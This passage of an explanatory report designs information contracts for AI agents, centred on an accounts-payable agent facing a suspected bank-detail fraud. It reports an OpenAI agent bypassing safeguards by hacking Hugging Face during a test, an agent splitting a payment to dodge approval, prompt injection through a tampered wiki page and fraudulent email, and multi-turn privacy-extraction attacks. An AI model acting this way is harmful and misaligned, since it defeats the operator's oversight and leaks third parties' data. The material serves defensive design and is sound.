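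When the highest-ranked source is too old, the agent should flag this instead of moving on to the next source. Otherwise, a fraudster could wait for the directory entry to expire, and the email would become the best available evidence.

If the conflict rule made an agent stop at every discrepancy, the agent would never use the ranking. One workable approach is for the agent to use the ranking when the disagreement has a known and harmless explanation, such as a newer version of a document replacing an older one. The agent stops when the lower-ranked source could be right and a mistake would be hard to undo. For example, a person doesn't need to review "Main St." in the email and "Main Street" in the directory, but does need to review two different account numbers.

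Information in an agent's context may justify asking the user a question without justifying an action. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. A user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant, and the context includes an old order confirmation email that mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant and then ask whether to add a note about the allergy. The model should neither ignore the email nor add the note without asking. thezvi finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts, but agrees with the broader point.

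### When a lookup returns nothing

Ranking assumes that each source has supplied a value. Song's four evidence statuses cover the cases where it may not have. For the vendor directory, they work out as follows:

| Status | What happened | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The directory returned an entry with an account number | This is the account on file |
| Empty match | The lookup worked and found no entry for this vendor | The company has no account on file, if the directory covers all vendors |
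| Lookup error | The directory timed out | Nothing |
| Stale | The entry is older than the maximum age | This was the account on file, and someone needs to confirm it |

A *verified negative* is a justified conclusion that something doesn't exist or that a value really is zero. A search that runs without error and finds no record doesn't establish this by itself, because the source may be incomplete. If a vendor directory omits the vendors of a recently acquired subsidiary, an empty match for one of them is very weak evidence that the vendor doesn't exist. Song therefore has the contract state whether an empty match counts as a verified negative.

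Song demonstrates the difference with a small program, containing no language model, that must allocate 600 kilowatts of demand between two data-center sites. The second site has 400 kilowatts available, and the record for the first is missing. One version used a common coding shortcut that replaces a missing value with zero. It reported a complete allocation with 200 kilowatts of demand unserved. The version that followed the contract returned "insufficient evidence", named the missing site and gave no allocation. When the first site had a verified capacity of zero, both versions correctly reported the 200-kilowatt shortage.

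The demonstration has only three test cases, so it shows how the error arises but not how often. It also shows that the fix has to come before a language model reads the result. Nothing in the text "200 kilowatts unserved" indicates that a record was missing, so even a very careful model would pass on the false shortage. The system has to attach the status to the value at lookup and keep the two together from then on.

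An agent may be under pressure to guess when required evidence is missing. In one of Song's test scenarios, an agent checks product reviews against a moderation policy, but the policy service is unavailable and the user presses for a best guess, yes or no. The correct outcome is for the agent to say it can't retrieve the policy, leave the review unpublished and send it to a person.

Song distinguishes three ways an agent can leave a task incomplete. To *abstain* is to withhold a conclusion or action because the evidence is missing, stale or contradictory, and to disclose the reason. To *escalate* is to pass the decision to an accountable person. To *clarify* is to ask the caller about an ambiguity in the request. If a company records only "not completed", it can't tell whether it needs better data, more reviewers or clearer requests.

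The accounts-payable agent might need all of these. It abstains if the directory times out, and it escalates an invoice above 5,000 euros even if every source agrees. If an employee asks it to "pay the Miller invoice" and there are two, it asks which one. It must ask the employee, who is the caller, rather than the email's sender, who is only a source. The sender may be a fraudster, so their confirmation of the account number would not verify it.

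An agent could follow all of these rules by referring every invoice to a person, but then it wouldn't save anyone any work. Song therefore also counts *avoidable abstentions*, cases in which the agent had the evidence and authority to proceed but didn't.

### How model vendors rank instructions

Vendors already train their models to rank instructions by the role label of the message they arrive in, so contract writers have a starting point for deciding which instructions carry authority. The vendors' published rules describe whose instructions should prevail.

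OpenAI published the current version of its rules on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The ranking predates this version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it the *chain of command*, which includes the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model's work within the bounds set by both.

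thezvi compared the new text with the previous one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The Spec remains the only source of *root-level* instructions, the highest kind. Users can explicitly override *user-level* principles. *Guidelines* are weak defaults, which the model may set aside when the context implies that it should.

When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check first, and place the order if the user confirms the exception. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. Likewise, if an employee tells the agent in the chat window to ask before paying more than 5,000 euros, a later message there can cancel that instruction. A limit meant to bind employees has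 to come from a higher level or from outside the model.

Documents and web pages have no place in this ranking by default. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ignore instructions it finds in them. But users often want the model to follow a document, and they can give that document limited authority. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to apply the new security rules on a company's internal wiki, and the page contains an order to switch off two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The model should pause and ask for confirmation before it changes any setting, because someone may have tampered with the page.

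Anthropic calls the parties whose instructions count "principals". *Claude's new constitution*, which introduced the constitution in January 2026, lists them as Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. A vendor who emails the accounts-payable agent is not a principal. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters, including tool integrations. According to its summary of the constitution, Anthropic wants Claude to put these guidelines ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, but never ahead of the constitution as a whole.

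A company that relies on either ranking depends on its harness to attach the right labels, and harnesses do this differently. The rankings also cover only instructions, not whether information is accurate, so an outdated account number in the system prompt still gets the highest label the harness can give.

### How much to leave to the model

The argument for relying on trained behavior is that nobody can write a rule for everything. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the goal as a model that understands its situation well enough to construct the rules itself and can find the best action where such rules would fail. OpenAI similarly says, in a passage thezvi quotes, that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users did not fully anticipate.

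In the invoice example, suppose someone with access to the directory changed the vendor's account number an hour before the email arrived. The two numbers would now match, so a check that compares them would pass. An experienced clerk would wonder about the timing, and a capable model might too. An agent can also cause harm without making a forbidden tool call. For example, the email's sender could try to persuade the agent to describe the new account to the reviewer as a routine update. A payment rule can't detect a misleading sentence in a summary, so the company depends on the model to resist that persuasion.

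The vendors themselves don't promise full compliance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that users can find out how well the models comply only by testing them in use. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and reports departures in the system cards it publishes about each model.

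These statements don't include a failure rate. The AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues give a rough idea of it for older models, since a planted instruction succeeds there only if the agent acts on text that should have no authority. Without a defense, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes acted on such text, but much less often than GPT-4o. Current models may do better, but the tests don't show by how much, and they cover planted instructions, not conflicts such as those between a developer and a user.

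Even a low success rate for attacks is a problem when the attacker can try again, and malicious emails cost almost nothing to send. If each email had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, a hundred emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Models can also break rules without an attacker. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* links the update to growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. CNA presents the incident as an example of a model bypassing safeguards while pursuing an assigned goal.

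Another objection is that the vendor controls the ranking and can change it. OpenAI replaced its August 18 version after about ten weeks. The revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can override it. thezvi regrets the change but cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference. Even if that assessment is right, a company that had based a contract term on the old level would have had to notice the change and check its effect.

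In Song's approach, the model proposes actions, and code outside the model authorizes and executes them. The access checks and approval steps must work even when the model has followed an instruction in a retrieved document, and the agent may not get around a refusal by trying another tool. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* uses the heading "Retrieved text informs, it never gates" for the same idea.

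The outside checks seem essential for the payee, the amount and the recipients of email. A program can easily compare these with a record, and mistakes in them are hard to reverse. The model is better suited to reading the invoice, noticing what seems wrong and explaining it to the reviewer. The two can work together if the company lets the model stop a payment but never release one. A model deceived by a fraudulent email can then still write a misleading note, but it can't send the money. One that flags too many payments will take up some of the reviewers' time.

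### Assigning trust for the invoice

The contract might contain the following entries for the agent's five sources. The company would decide the ages, and these are only plausible values.

| Source | Evidence for | Maximum age | Instruction authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment policy | The approval limit in force | Checked again for each payment | Sets approval limits; a higher limit needs confirmation from finance |
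| Vendor directory | The vendor's name and account | 12 months since the last confirmation with the vendor | None |
| Purchase orders | What the company ordered and at what price | Read again at the time of payment | None |
| Inbound email | The amount billed, and the fact that the sender claims a new account | The message in question | None |
| Team chat | Leads for a reviewer to follow up | 30 days | None, even for managers |

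The entry for the team chat may look harsh because managers have the authority to approve payments, but they exercise it through the approval queue, where the system can verify who is approving what. The agent can't read the chat for this invoice, so the entry matters only if a reviewer later lets the agent search a channel.

Of the five sources, only the payment policy has any authority to instruct the agent, and it needs an explicit delegation because a model that ignores instructions in documents by default could otherwise ignore the policy's limits. The system prompt can state that the agent must follow the approval limits in the finance department's policy. This delegation covers only the limits, so if someone added an instruction to the policy to skip the directory check, the agent should pause as it would for the wiki page. The company can also let a lower limit take effect immediately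 and hold a higher one until finance confirms it, because only a higher limit expands what the agent may do.

Suppose the document search returns both versions of the policy despite the reduced scope. The contract ranks the version in force above any archived one, even if the archived file was saved more recently. The limit is then 5,000 euros, and the 7,200-euro payment needs approval. To apply that ranking, the harness needs a reliable record of which version is in force. Without one, the limit counts as unresolved. The agent can still safely send the invoice to a reviewer, because the 5,000-euro policy requires approval and the 10,000-euro policy presumably doesn't forbid asking for it. The agent should also report that it found two versions, so that finance can remove one. If no action complies with both sides of a conflict, the agent has to stop.

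It would be safer still not to make the agent interpret the limit. Song recommends that ordinary code apply explicit business rules before the results reach the agent. If the payment service itself requires approval for payments above 5,000 euros, it makes no difference which version the model has read.

One of OpenAI's own examples is very close to the case of the new bank account. Clubic reports that a model allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking must still stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. Clubic adds that fraudsters posing as suppliers often begin by announcing new bank details.

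Under the contract, the directory takes precedence over the email on account details, and the email cannot be used to change the payee, so the agent must not pay into the new account. The old account isn't a safe choice either, because the vendor may have closed it, and paying into it would also hide the warning that something has changed. The agent therefore abstains from paying because the evidence conflicts, and escalates because the amount is above the limit.

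The reviewer now has to decide whether the company owes the 7,200 euros and which account should receive them, and a single approval shouldn't cover both decisions. Song requires an approval to apply to a specific entity and a scope shown on the screen, and warns that an interface can display "insufficient evidence" as a green card marked "Confirmed". The approval screen should show both account numbers and the source of each, with no button for paying into the new one.

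To settle the second question, someone in purchasing calls the vendor on a phone number the company had before the email arrived. If the vendor knows nothing about a new account, the company has stopped a fraud. If the vendor confirms the change, purchasing updates the directory and the agent looks up the account again. The agent can then request approval to pay the new account under its original grant, which covers payments to whichever account the directory lists.

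## Stating what the information may be used for

While someone in purchasing calls the vendor, the agent's context still holds the directory entry, the purchase order and the email. The contract's trust entries cover which of these the agent should believe and which it should obey, but not what it may do with their contents.

This question didn't arise under the reduced grant because the agent couldn't send email. Suppose the company restores that tool so that reviewers no longer have to tell vendors when they will be paid. The agent is allowed to tell a vendor the payment date but not the account on file, and its read permissions don't distinguish between the two.

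The problem grows when several agents share data. TechRadar's *AI security is not enough*, an opinion piece by a marketing director at the data company Denodo, gives the example of a financial firm whose customer-service, fraud and lending systems may all legitimately read a customer's account information. Some information that helps detect fraud may be inappropriate for deciding whether that customer gets a particular product. The lending system could still use it without failing any login or permission check.

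### One flow in five terms

Helen Nissenbaum, who works on the ethics of information technology, argues that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the social setting in which people shared it. She set out this influential theory, called *contextual integrity*, in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). For example, a doctor may pass a patient's symptoms to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The symptoms are equally sensitive in both cases, so marking them "confidential" wouldn't distinguish the appropriate disclosure from the inappropriate one.

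Judging a flow requires five terms: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information passes. Examples of such conditions are the subject's consent, a promise of confidentiality and a legal duty to report. One flow of the accounts-payable agent looks like this:

| Term | Permitted flow |
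|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, acting for the company |
| Recipient | The company's bank |
| Subject | The vendor |
| Type of information | The vendor's account number |
| Transmission principle | Only to carry out a payment the company has approved |

If the recipient changes to whoever emailed the invoice, the flow becomes wrongful, even though the other four terms stay the same. That person may be the vendor, but the company doesn't know this yet.

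A change to only the transmission principle is harder to detect. Suppose the bank receives the number so that it can offer the vendor a loan. The sender, the recipient and the data are the same as in the permitted flow, so an access-control list would allow both flows.

The five terms are a useful form for a contract writer to fill in, but the writer has to find the norms elsewhere. Medicine has long-standing norms, but for a payment agent, someone at the company has to ask what vendors expect when they hand over their bank details. Nissenbaum doesn't treat existing norms as final, since a new practice may serve the purposes of a setting better than the old one. People can disagree about whether it does, and a program can't settle that disagreement.

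*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way to put the idea into practice. An assistant would hold one credential for work and another for private life, and services would reject actions that cross the boundary, such as completing a personal form with information from work documents. A service can easily check the credential, but it can't tell from a completed form where the agent read the answers, so the harness would also have to keep the two contexts apart.

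The five terms fit less well when no information is passed on. Suppose the agent concludes from a vendor's old emails that the vendor won't complain, and so pays that vendor last. No information has left the company, but a rule about the purposes for which the agent may use the emails can cover this case.

### Purpose limitation and what regulators expect of agents

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. This principle, called *purpose limitation*, doesn't forbid every new use. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible when neither consent nor a specific law covers it, the organization must consider several factors under Article 6(4): how closely the new purpose relates to the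 original one, the circumstances in which the data was collected, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

The GDPR protects people, not companies. It covers a sole trader's account number and the names and phone numbers of any supplier's staff, but not a large supplier's account number. The same field in the vendor directory can therefore be subject to legal limits for one vendor and only the company's own limits for another. Writing one contract term that satisfies the stricter case is simpler.

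*Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Egemenoglu, lists four authorities that published documents on agents between November 2025 and March 2026: the European Data Protection Supervisor, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Spain's AEPD and Turkey's KVKK.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says that organizations using open-ended agents may be tempted to define the purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. The ICO wants a clear purpose for each stage of processing, and says organizations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Some of the people it consulted favored wider access from the start because they thought more context helps an agent learn and give better results. They may be right about performance, but under the ICO's approach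 the organization still needs a justifiable reason for the access.

A good way to test a stated purpose is to look for a tempting use that it rules out. For example, "paying vendors what the company owes them" rules out ranking vendors by how easily they could be talked into a discount, while "supporting the finance department" rules out almost nothing.

The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) says that using an AI agent "is not a purpose in itself". If an agent takes over a clerk's work and consults the same services, the processing is unchanged and the company doesn't need a new legal basis, though it would need one for any additional processing. The AEPD also wants designers to prohibit reuse for secondary purposes that lack a legal basis.

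Memory makes such reuse easy. In one of the AEPD's examples, a customer-service agent stores past complaints to improve its future answers, and may bring other customers' data into each new case. The AEPD warns against sharing one memory between different processing activities. If the accounts-payable agent saved a note that a vendor often disputes deductions, and purchasing later used the same agent to choose suppliers, the note could affect a decision it was not collected for.

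An agent may also find new uses for information by itself. The ICO expects that future systems might repurpose information, or look for more of it, to pursue a goal that a person set. Egemenoglu reports that the KVKK sees similar risks when agents reuse information across tasks and when the scope of processing changes over time, and that the legal basis may need to be reassessed continuously.

Detailed rules are still being developed. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), an ICO director writes that guidance on agents is due in spring 2027. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data-protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agents in November 2026. According to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*, the resolution restates existing data-protection duties and the importance of human oversight. Ireland's regulator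 has dealt with five organizations over launches of agents in the EU. ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* reports that the regulator found it was still unclear how the AI processes personal data.

### Keeping the purpose with the data

Computer scientists have looked for ways to let a program check purposes. In *purpose-based access control*, which Byun, Bertino and Li proposed in 2005, a database stores the allowed and prohibited purposes alongside the data. Each request states a purpose p, and the database releases the item d only if

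p ∈ Allowed(d) and p ∉ Prohibited(d)

For the account number in the vendor directory, a contract might allow the purpose "vendor payment" and prohibit "marketing" and "answering outside inquiries". The agent could then look up the number to pay an invoice, but not to answer the email's sender.

Arranging purposes in a tree keeps the lists of permissions and prohibitions short. A permission for "vendor payment" can also cover "refund to vendor" beneath it, and a prohibition can exclude part of a branch.

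The check is reliable only if the stated purpose is accurate. Byun, Bertino and Li had users declare their purpose and checked it against their roles. An agent's model shouldn't set its own purpose, because an email that causes it to look up an account can also cause it to label the lookup as part of a payment. The harness can set the purpose instead, based on the event that started the task, such as the arrival of an invoice.

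Even an honestly stated purpose applies only when the agent reads the information. The agent may look up the number to make a payment and still have it in its context ten minutes later, when it writes to the vendor.

*Usage control* continues the checks after the read. In the model that Park and Sandhu published in 2004, a system can reassess permission while someone is using the data and withdraw it midway. The model has three kinds of rule:

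- *Authorizations* depend on who is using what. The agent may put the account number into a payment order for this vendor.
- *Obligations* are things the user has to do. The agent's harness must keep the number out of saved memory when the task ends.
- *Conditions* concern the surrounding circumstances. The payment system must be open for business.

If finance cancels the invoice while the agent is preparing the payment, permission to use the number ends, and the payment service should reject the order.

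Rules like these amount to the "strings" that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to put on information. They work best where software can observe each use, as when a media player counts how often someone has watched a rented film. Software can't observe a language model's use of information this way, because the model can paraphrase an item, and the item can influence a decision without being mentioned. Rules on use therefore have to apply where code outside the model handles its payment orders, outgoing messages and writes to memory.

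### What the agent can work out

An agent can also infer information that none of its sources contains. *Context Stewardship*, a February 2026 essay on Stanford Law School's website, gives the example of an assistant with access to a calendar, email and a customer database. The calendar shows a medical appointment, an email thread mentions test results, and the database lists an insurance tier. The assistant infers a health condition from these details. Someone reviewed and approved each source, but nobody decided whether the assistant could draw that conclusion.

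The essay's second example uses less obviously sensitive data. A senior engineer is contributing less code, has several midday calendar blocks marked "personal", and recently viewed internal pages on share vesting and the company's non-compete policy. An assistant with access to all three sources can infer that the engineer may be about to leave. The inference could easily be wrong, and it could still harm the engineer's career.

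Regulators have the same concern. Mondaq's *Turkish DPA Publishes New Guidance On “Agentic AI”* reports the KVKK's view that seemingly limited data can lead to more sensitive results once a system links it with other data. The ICO tells organizations to assess whether an agent could infer *special category data*, such as health information, even if the agent's purpose doesn't involve any. If it could, they need a lawful basis and must tell people this is possible, or they can restrict the inference by technical means.

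The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of sources. Three sources have only four combinations of two or more. Fifteen sources have 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs alone, and 32,752 combinations in all, which is too many for any committee to review. The total comes from the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to include or leave out each source, minus the empty set and the 15 single sources.

*Context Stewardship* therefore proposes a rule of *least-context-necessary*. An agent that can reach ten sources but needs three for a task should get only those three, even if each of the other seven is harmless on its own. The rule resembles least privilege, but its purpose is to limit what the agent can conclude. The accounts-payable agent's inventory had six sources of company data, counting saved memory, which allow 57 combinations of two or more. The reduced grant leaves four sources and 11 combinations.

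These figures measure how much there is to review, not how dangerous it is. Most combinations are harmless, and the agent needs some of them to do its job. For example, it couldn't detect the changed bank account without comparing the email with the directory. The count also treats a whole mailbox as one source, although ten years of email may reveal more than a dozen small databases could.

The essay's main proposal is *Inference Boundary Mapping*, a document that lists which conclusions an agent may draw from each combination of sources. Technical staff work out what the agent could infer, and legal and compliance staff decide which inferences fit the purpose of the access. They do this before deployment and review the document periodically. The boundary depends on the use case, so a scheduling assistant and a workforce-planning assistant would have different limits even with identical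 sources. For the invoice, part of the map might look like this:

| Sources combined | Permitted conclusion | Excluded conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Email and vendor directory | Whether the account numbers match | Whether the vendor is short of money |
| Email and purchase order | Whether the amount billed agrees with the order | How far the vendor might lower its price |
| Email and payment policy | Whether the payment needs approval | How to split the payment to avoid approval |

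The last row shows why it is useful to state what information may be used for. An agent that knows the 5,000-euro limit and the 7,200-euro amount can use the policy to avoid approval by making two payments of 3,600 euros, which defeats the policy's purpose.

Nobody can list every such conclusion in advance. A reviewer might never think of the split payment until an agent attempted it. *Context Stewardship* concedes that no review before deployment will fully anticipate what an agent with fifteen sources can infer, and that the boundaries will sometimes be wrong or incomplete. Trying to set them is still worthwhile because, as the essay argues, without boundaries the company accepts every possible inference by default and may later be unable to explain who authorized one.

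Reducing the number of sources helps, as the figures above show, but limiting the map to one use case helps more because the company can then list the permitted conclusions and exclude everything else. An accounts-payable agent needs perhaps a dozen permitted conclusions, while a general workplace assistant would need far more, many of them disputed. In the essay's example, an assistant with access to email, meeting transcripts, project tools and peer reviews might compare people's meeting load with their completed tasks to suggest a fairer distribution of work. It might also use the tone of their emails and their colleagues' reviews to predict their performance ratings. Both uses draw on the same data, but the first seems helpful and the second invasive.

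The company can also control outputs. A program can't check whether a model has drawn a conclusion about someone's health, although the essay calls the map "auditable and enforceable". The program can, however, restrict where such a conclusion could go. If the agent's note to the reviewer can contain only the invoice, the order and a reason from a fixed list, the agent can't use it to comment on the vendor's health. Similarly, the payment service can add up all payments for one invoice, which stops the split payment from working even if nobody thought to exclude it.

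Some information need not reach the agent at all. The AEPD suggests that someone checking whether an employee is on a guest list could ask the organizer instead of downloading every guest's name. The directory could report only "match" or "no match" for the account number in the email. The agent would then have no account number to reveal, although the approval screen could still display it to the reviewer. But the AEPD warns that a series of harmless-looking replies can let an outsider reconstruct confidential information, so the company should also limit how many such questions the agent answers for one sender.

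Output controls can't stop a hidden inference from influencing a choice. An agent that suspects a vendor is ill might refer that vendor's invoices more often and give a permitted reason each time. The objection therefore applies strongly to a general assistant, whose uses nobody can list. For an agent with one job and few outputs, a short list of permitted conclusions is practical and prevents most of the harm.

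### Whether agents keep information where it belongs

A company could also explain the norms to the model and trust it to follow them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works when someone is trying to extract the information. In its September 2026 experiments, an agent has legitimate access to one person's private data and talks with an outsider over several turns. The outsider can't see the agent's instructions or memory and doesn't use prompt injection.

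In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife Emily wants to learn it. The agent's prompt contains a strict procedure from an earlier project, SPR. When someone requests information, the agent must check the sender's identity, ask Mark for consent, and wait for a reply from his authenticated account. The prompt therefore states the transmission principle clearly. The agent leaked 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items under the attacks that SPR had found, such as false urgency and faked consent.

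The procedure begins only if the model recognizes a request for information, so Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that don't look like one. The first presents the request as joint work on a shared document. The second gets the agent to reveal facts through what it leaves unchanged. The third makes the request in one channel and gets the disclosure in another. Leakage rose to between 43.8% and 75.6%. The consent rule was still in the prompt, but the model didn't recognize that it applied.

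Given this result, a contract should restrict where the agent may write information rather than which requests it may answer. "Do not answer requests for bank details" relies on the model's judgment of what counts as a request, whereas code can check compliance with "Do not write stored bank details anywhere that people outside the company can read" by looking at where the text ends up. Under the second wording, entering the details in a vendor's form counts as disclosing them to the vendor, just as giving them in answer to a question does.

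The researchers also built a defense, FlowSeal, that checks every write or share outside the agent's conversation. It limited leakage to 0–3.3% across eight attacks, including the three new ones. The agent scored 72.4% on legitimate tasks, slightly below the 75.9% for the best of five other defenses. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack based on omissions leaked 34.7% of items under a defense called PrivacyChecker and none under FlowSeal. The same team designed the new attacks and the defense, and an attacker who studies FlowSeal may do better. The large difference between the two approaches is still strong evidence against leaving disclosure to the model's judgment.

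Agents also overshare when nobody is attacking them. In their review of earlier work, Shim and colleagues describe PrivacyLens, a benchmark that showed that knowing a privacy norm doesn't ensure an agent follows it while using tools. Prompts that stressed privacy reduced inappropriate disclosures but didn't eliminate them. Another benchmark, CIMemories, tests how agents reuse stored facts about a user across many tasks, the memory problem that concerns the AEPD. SPILLAGE covers disclosures through clicks, scrolling and navigation, some of which a check on outgoing text alone would miss.

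Refusing to share any private information also fails when a task requires it. MAGPIE studies collaborations in which the parties need some private information to reach a joint result. TRAP tests whether a model can use a private field in an authorized tool call and still refuse to reveal it in conversation. If the accounts-payable agent handles the account number itself, it has to do the same, putting the number in the payment order but keeping it out of the reply to the vendor.

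## Writing the contract down

The company has now decided what the accounts-payable agent may read, how far to trust each source, and where the account number may go. Someone still has to put these decisions into one document. According to Song, when a software team leaves gaps in its requirements, its coding assistant fills each one with its own default, and nobody reviews those defaults until one fails.

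Several published formats could serve as a starting point. They were designed for different problems, so each covers some of the terms well and cannot express others.

### What the existing formats cover

Song's *behavior contract* comes closest to what the invoice agent needs. It is a file in YAML, a text format that both people and programs can read, and it has six blocks:

- The header gives the contract's version, status and owner.
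- *Situation* describes what starts the task, what must be true beforehand, and which outcomes are acceptable.
- *Grounding* covers the information behind the decision.
- *Behavior* lists what the agent must and must not do, and when it should clarify, abstain or escalate.
- *Interactions* covers what a handoff must include and who owns the decision.
- *Acceptance criteria* set how reliably the agent must follow the rules in tests.

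The grounding block has five fields: definitions, required evidence, source authority, freshness rules and memory rules. Source authority ranks the company's systems of record, so it concerns evidential trust, not instruction authority. Sayali's rules on ranking and freshness would fit directly into the block. The memory rules keep sessions separate and prevent the agent's own conclusions or a user's preferences from overwriting an authoritative rule. For example, a saved note that "this vendor's invoices never need approval" couldn't replace the finance department's limit.

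Each contract covers one consequential decision, with one trigger and one accountable owner, so paying an invoice and updating a vendor's bank details would need separate contracts. The contract never mentions tools, software settings or the engineers' files, so engineers can replace the payment tool without asking finance to approve a new text. The engineers' files refer to the contract by rule number.

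Song's template is incomplete as a context contract. It has no field for the data scope, which goes into the engineers' configuration, or for recipients or purposes. It addresses instruction authority only by banning the following of embedded instructions. A contract can be marked "deprecated", but the template has no field for an end date.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, also adapts Design by Contract, with more mathematics. A contract is a tuple

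C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

P contains the preconditions, which must hold when the agent starts. I contains the invariants, which must hold in every state, and G contains the governance constraints, which apply to every action, such as a payment. The agent must never break a hard constraint. It may briefly break a soft one, such as keeping a professional tone, if it returns to compliance within a set number of steps, using the corrective actions in R.

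In Bhardwaj's example, an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of completing 100 steps without a violation. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations, the probability that none remains unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. Recovery works for tone but not for disclosure, because an account number sent to a stranger can't be taken back. Most clauses about information therefore belong among the hard constraints, where the probability of full compliance stays at 0.37 unless code outside the model blocks violations.

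One of Bhardwaj's examples of a hard invariant is that the agent may access data only from authorized sources. The format accepts any condition that a program can evaluate, so a company could also add a limit on the data's age. But it has no dedicated fields for ranking the sources or stating a purpose, and the list of authorized sources has to come from elsewhere. The accompanying software found every violation in a benchmark of 200 scenarios, but these were synthetic records with the violations already marked. The result confirms that the software applies contracts correctly but doesn't show whether people write the right ones. In separate tests with seven live models, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%.

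*Agent Contracts* defines a contract as a seven-part tuple, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), covering inputs, outputs, skills, resource budgets, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. It emphasizes budgets because of failures like its opening example, in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Only the inputs and skills concern information. The skills list the tools and fields of knowledge the agent may use, and the inputs specify the format of what it receives. An invoice with a fraudster's correctly formatted account number would therefore satisfy the input specification. The time limit is more useful for a context contract. An active contract always ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, which makes it clear whether an old permission still applies.

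*Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025), from the Linux Foundation project Bitol, defines a format for contracts that describe datasets. According to Data Contract CLI's *Open Data Contract Standard*, the documentation of a command-line tool that uses the format, one YAML file describes a dataset's structure, meaning, quality, ownership and location. The standard has fields for the data's purpose, limitations and recommended usage, but all three are optional and hold descriptions for people to read.

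The producer can also promise service levels. The examples in Bitol's *service level agreement* section include how long the producer keeps the data and when support ends. The command-line tool turns two kinds of promise, freshness and retention, into automatic checks. As Data Contract CLI's *Define your Service Levels* explains, the freshness check compares the age of the newest date in a column with the limit. This is the wrong test for the vendor directory, because if someone confirmed one vendor's account this morning, the whole directory counts as fresh, however old the other entries are. The invoice agent needs a check on the age of the entry it is about to use.

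A data contract also serves all consumers of a dataset, so it is a poor place for one agent's permissions. The older *Data Contract Specification* leaves these to a separate "data usage agreement" between one provider and one consumer, which is closer to a context contract. The agreement has start and end dates and helps the provider track who uses the data and for what purposes.

The last candidate comes from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an architecture proposal without experiments. Its record of a delegated task lists the agent, the allowed capabilities, the data scope, the time interval and the terms for revoking the task. Song's template lacks the data scope and an end date.

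| Format | Data scope | Evidential trust | Instruction authority | Permitted use | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior contract | In separate configuration | Ranking, ages, required evidence | A ban on embedded instructions | No field | Status only |
| Agent Behavioral Contract | As a custom condition | As a custom condition | No field | As a custom condition | No field |
| Agent Contract | Input format and skills | No field | No field | No field | Duration and end states |
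| Open Data Contract Standard | One dataset | Quality and freshness | No field | Optional description | End-of-life date |
| AOS delegation record | Yes | Confidence thresholds | Authority of the delegating party | Obligations | Time interval and revocation |

These formats cover instruction authority least well. None has a field for the decisions each source may influence, though Zhou and Zhang want those decisions recorded. The simplest solution for the invoice agent is to take Song's layout, add a data scope and an end date, and write new clauses for authority and use. Where a source already has a data contract, the new document can refer to it for the meaning of the fields.

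### Which part of a contract does the work

A full contract takes time to write. In September 2026, Ye tested whether a list of permitted tables would be enough (*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, 2026). Ye, who also co-wrote *Agent Contracts*, had agents answer questions about a payments database by writing database queries in SQL. The questions came from DABStep, a benchmark by the payments company Adyen and Hugging Face.

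The hard questions depend on facts that the column names don't show. In the table of fee rules, for example, a blank field means the rule applies to every value of that field. An agent that reads the blank as "unknown" writes a query that runs without error but returns a wrong fee.

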